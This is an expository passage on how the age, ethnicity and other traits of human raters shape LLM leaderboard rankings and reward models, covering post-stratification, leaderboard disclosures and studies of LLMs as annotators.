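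Some of this movement must be noise. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each model appeared in about 130 to 190 on average. A win rate based on 150 comparisons has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so chance could move them several places. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) gives the same warning about its own subgroup rankings. But the age groups in HUMAINE were about as large as the others, so noise cannot easily explain why the shift for age was twice the shift for ethnicity.

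The shifts may reflect what people asked as well as what they liked. Participants in both studies chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found that topics varied by demographic group. If older people ask more about health, a model that is good at health questions will rank higher among them, even if younger people would judge the same answers the same way. The HUMAINE ranking model has no term for topic. Having people of different ages judge the same conversations would separate the two explanations.

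Three employees of Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, wrote the HUMAINE paper, and Prolific supplied the study's participants. The company stands to gain if developers conclude that they need demographically balanced panels. The authors have released the data, so others can check the rankings. PRISM also recruited through Prolific, although its authors came mainly from universities and other companies.

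### Reweighting votes to a population

Researchers can correct for a skewed pool of voters by post-stratification, which means estimating preferences within each group and then averaging the groups in proportion to their share of the population. In the two-model example, suppose that 800 young and 200 old people vote, but only 20% of the population is young. A wins the raw vote with 64%, but its corrected share is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, so B wins after the correction.

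The correction makes the estimate less certain, because the 200 old voters now count for 80% of the result. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 52%. The sample is therefore too small to be sure that B would win in the population.

Petrova and colleagues build this into a version of the Bradley–Terry model that also predicts ties. Each language model has a general skill θ and an adjustment *u* for each age, ethnic and political group. The adjustments average zero across the groups of each type. The skill in the population is

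θ + (1/√3) × (Σ *w u* for age + Σ *w u* for ethnicity + Σ *w u* for politics),

where *w* is a group's share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The method also pulls each group's estimates towards the overall result unless the data clearly support a difference, which reduces the noise in small groups.

To see how much the weights matter, suppose that a model's skill is adjusted by +0.3 for people aged 18 to 34, 0 for those aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 for those aged 55 and over. In a population split 30%, 30% and 40% among these groups, the adjustments would lower the model's average skill by 0.03. Among Showdown's users, 58.2% of whom are 18 to 34 and 7.4% are 55 or over, they would raise it by 0.15. Against a rival that all ages like equally, a model that won 50% of the votes that aren't ties in the first population would win about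 55% among Showdown's users. If the adjustments are of this size in HUMAINE, reweighting changes little there, because the recruiters had already found similar numbers of people in each age group.

Post-stratification corrects only for attributes that researchers recorded and included in the weights. HUMAINE's weights leave out gender and education, and they cover age, ethnicity and politics separately, so they would miss a preference found only among, say, older Black raters. The weights also work only if a 60-year-old on Prolific rates models like other people of that age, which is doubtful because people who take online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* makes this point about its own Prolific sample, which was matched to the US census on sex, age and region.

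### What leaderboards disclose about voters

Anyone can vote on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Its *FAQ*, as of September 2026, describes voters as a "diverse global community" that includes AI enthusiasts, students, researchers and everyday users, but gives no figures for age, sex, education or country. Arena releases some of its votes with the prompts and the models compared. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also uses the time, language and task type recorded for each vote. Outsiders can therefore compare rankings by language, but they cannot check whether voters' age changes the result or reweight the votes to match a population.

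According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased regardless of how often Arena shows each pair of models. This reweighting does not correct for some kinds of people voting more often than others.

Scale AI discloses much more about the users of its Showdown rankings. In September 2025 it reported that their median age was 31 and that 88.6% had a degree. About 32% lived in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Scale AI says it verifies users' age, country, education, profession and language, and it lets readers see separate rankings for these groups. It also advertises the rankings as representative, which is hard to reconcile with a pool in which one user in 14 is 55 or older. The technical report describes adjustments for the length, formatting and loading time of responses, but none for voter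 demographics.

The two companies also treat the votes differently. Scale AI promises not to give outsiders the preference data behind the rankings, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to Showdown's users but prevents independent checks. Arena publishes part of its data and shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters that some of their feedback helps developers build better models "for people like you".

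### Training and testing on the same kind of rater

Human votes can create a feedback loop. Developers often use them to train a reward model, which predicts which response people will prefer, and then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a change to a model raises its win rate by 10 percentage points among young voters and lowers it by 10 among old ones. The model gains 6 points on a leaderboard whose voters are 80% young and 20% old, but loses 6 in a population with the opposite mix. Testing the model on new votes from the same website would show the same gain because those votes share the skew, just as a random split preserves a skew in a medical dataset.

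Without demographic data on Arena's voters, nobody outside Arena can measure how much of a model's score comes from this. But there is evidence that the make-up of the raters affects training. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama models on PRISM ratings. One version used everyone's ratings. Another used only those from a panel of 145 people, chosen by lottery to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. A third used everyone's ratings, weighted by each rater's chance of selection for the panel.

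They then compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a representative US panel had drawn up in earlier work. The version trained on the 145 people did best, and the weighted version did better than the one trained on everyone equally. The main experiments used only one panel of 145, so part of that version's advantage may come from the particular people the lottery picked. The weighted version does not depend on a single draw, so its improvement is better evidence that demographic balance helped.

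Most developers could not repeat this experiment on their own data because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes, little is known about who annotated most datasets for training reward models. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models' preferences on controversial topics with those of different groups and found that the models matched several groups' preferences poorly. Telling a reward model in the prompt which group to represent was not enough to fix this.

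### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text or judge responses because people are slower and more expensive. These models could reproduce the judgments of some groups better than those of others, but studies have produced conflicting results.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three language models rate comments and emails from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They measured how often each model's label exactly matched those of human annotators of different genders, races and levels of education. The probability of a match ranged from 0.46 to 0.55 across the groups they compared, and the group the models agreed with more changed between datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better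 than their demographics did. Brown and colleagues concluded that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, reached a different conclusion with 23 models. With results combined across three tasks, all the models best matched the judgments of white and college-educated annotators, but they matched men and women equally well. The researchers compared the distribution of each model's ratings with that of each group's ratings using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

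In the study's example, four men and four women rated a comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive). The men gave two 2s and two 3s, while the women gave two 1s, a 3 and a 5. Both groups average 2.5, so comparing averages would miss the difference in spread. Turning one distribution into the other means moving each rating by one point on average. Counting exact matches loses other information, because it treats an error of one point the same as an error of four.

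The two studies agree about race where their data overlap. Both used POPQUORN for offensiveness and politeness, and both found that models tended to agree more with white annotators on those tasks. Brown and colleagues' contrary result for race comes from a set of toxicity ratings by online volunteers that Occhipinti and colleagues did not use. Neither study shows that the pattern holds for every task or pool of annotators. The studies agree less well about education, since Brown and colleagues found that models agreed less with college-educated annotators on offensiveness.

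The effects are also modest in both studies. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between white and Black annotators in the 2026 study was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a rating point. Part of this gap comes from the larger number of white annotators, which makes their distributions smoother and easier to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalized the number of annotators, the gap shrank, but the order stayed the same for these models.

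Telling a model to judge as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. Giving instruction-trained models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than the actual difference. A female profile raised them by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost the same as the average.

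Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, report a consistent mismatch between four small language models and young men from sub-Saharan Africa. They summarised each human annotator by how unexpected that person's labels were to the model, and the model by its labels that no human had chosen. They then calculated the share of each group that fell in the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. For these men the share was usually about 22%, compared with the 25% expected if group made no difference. These men were the largest group, with 169 people, so a shortage of them in the data does not explain the mismatch.

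The evidence for a real bias is weak, though. Among 169 people, the difference between 22% and 25% is about six people, which could easily be chance. The pattern was nearly identical across models only when Lai and colleagues built the models' summaries from other datasets. With summaries from the annotators' own dataset, the least similar group varied from model to model, and one of the four models was closer than average to these men.

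These results do not contradict HUMAINE. Age had the largest effect in HUMAINE, but Brown and colleagues did not test it, and the effect of ethnicity was smaller in HUMAINE too. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, age was the only attribute on which models differed, and most instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest annotators. A small difference between groups can also matter more in a ranking than in a labelling task. A five-point difference in agreement changes few labels, but a five-point change in win rate would be enough to reorder the five closely placed models on Showdown.

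### Learning the annotator instead of the task

Models can also learn the habits of individual annotators, much as the Parkinson's models learned to recognise individual voices. In many question-answering datasets, a few people write most of the questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested models on questions by people who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split. On two other datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the tests, by at most 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

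New annotators' questions might simply be harder, but *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) provides more direct evidence from questions about videos. A model trained on one annotator's questions learned to guess the answers to that person's other questions, but not to anyone else's. The paper therefore recommends splitting the data by annotator.

The same problem can make demographic information look more useful than it is. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 to predict how individual people would rate texts, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. For new texts rated by annotators who were in the training data, adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an ID number instead improved them much more. Neither helped predict the ratings of new annotators.

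The gains from demographics came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number, and the model can learn her personal habits. The models in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) lost little accuracy on new annotators in most of the datasets tested, but that doesn't show that information about the annotator helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that such information didn't improve predictions for new annotators.

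The demographic mix of voters can determine a ranking even when demographics barely predict any one person's vote. Suppose 55% of young voters and 45% of old voters prefer model A. Guessing each vote from the person's age would be right only 55% of the time, but A would win on a website with mostly young voters and lose on one with mostly old voters.
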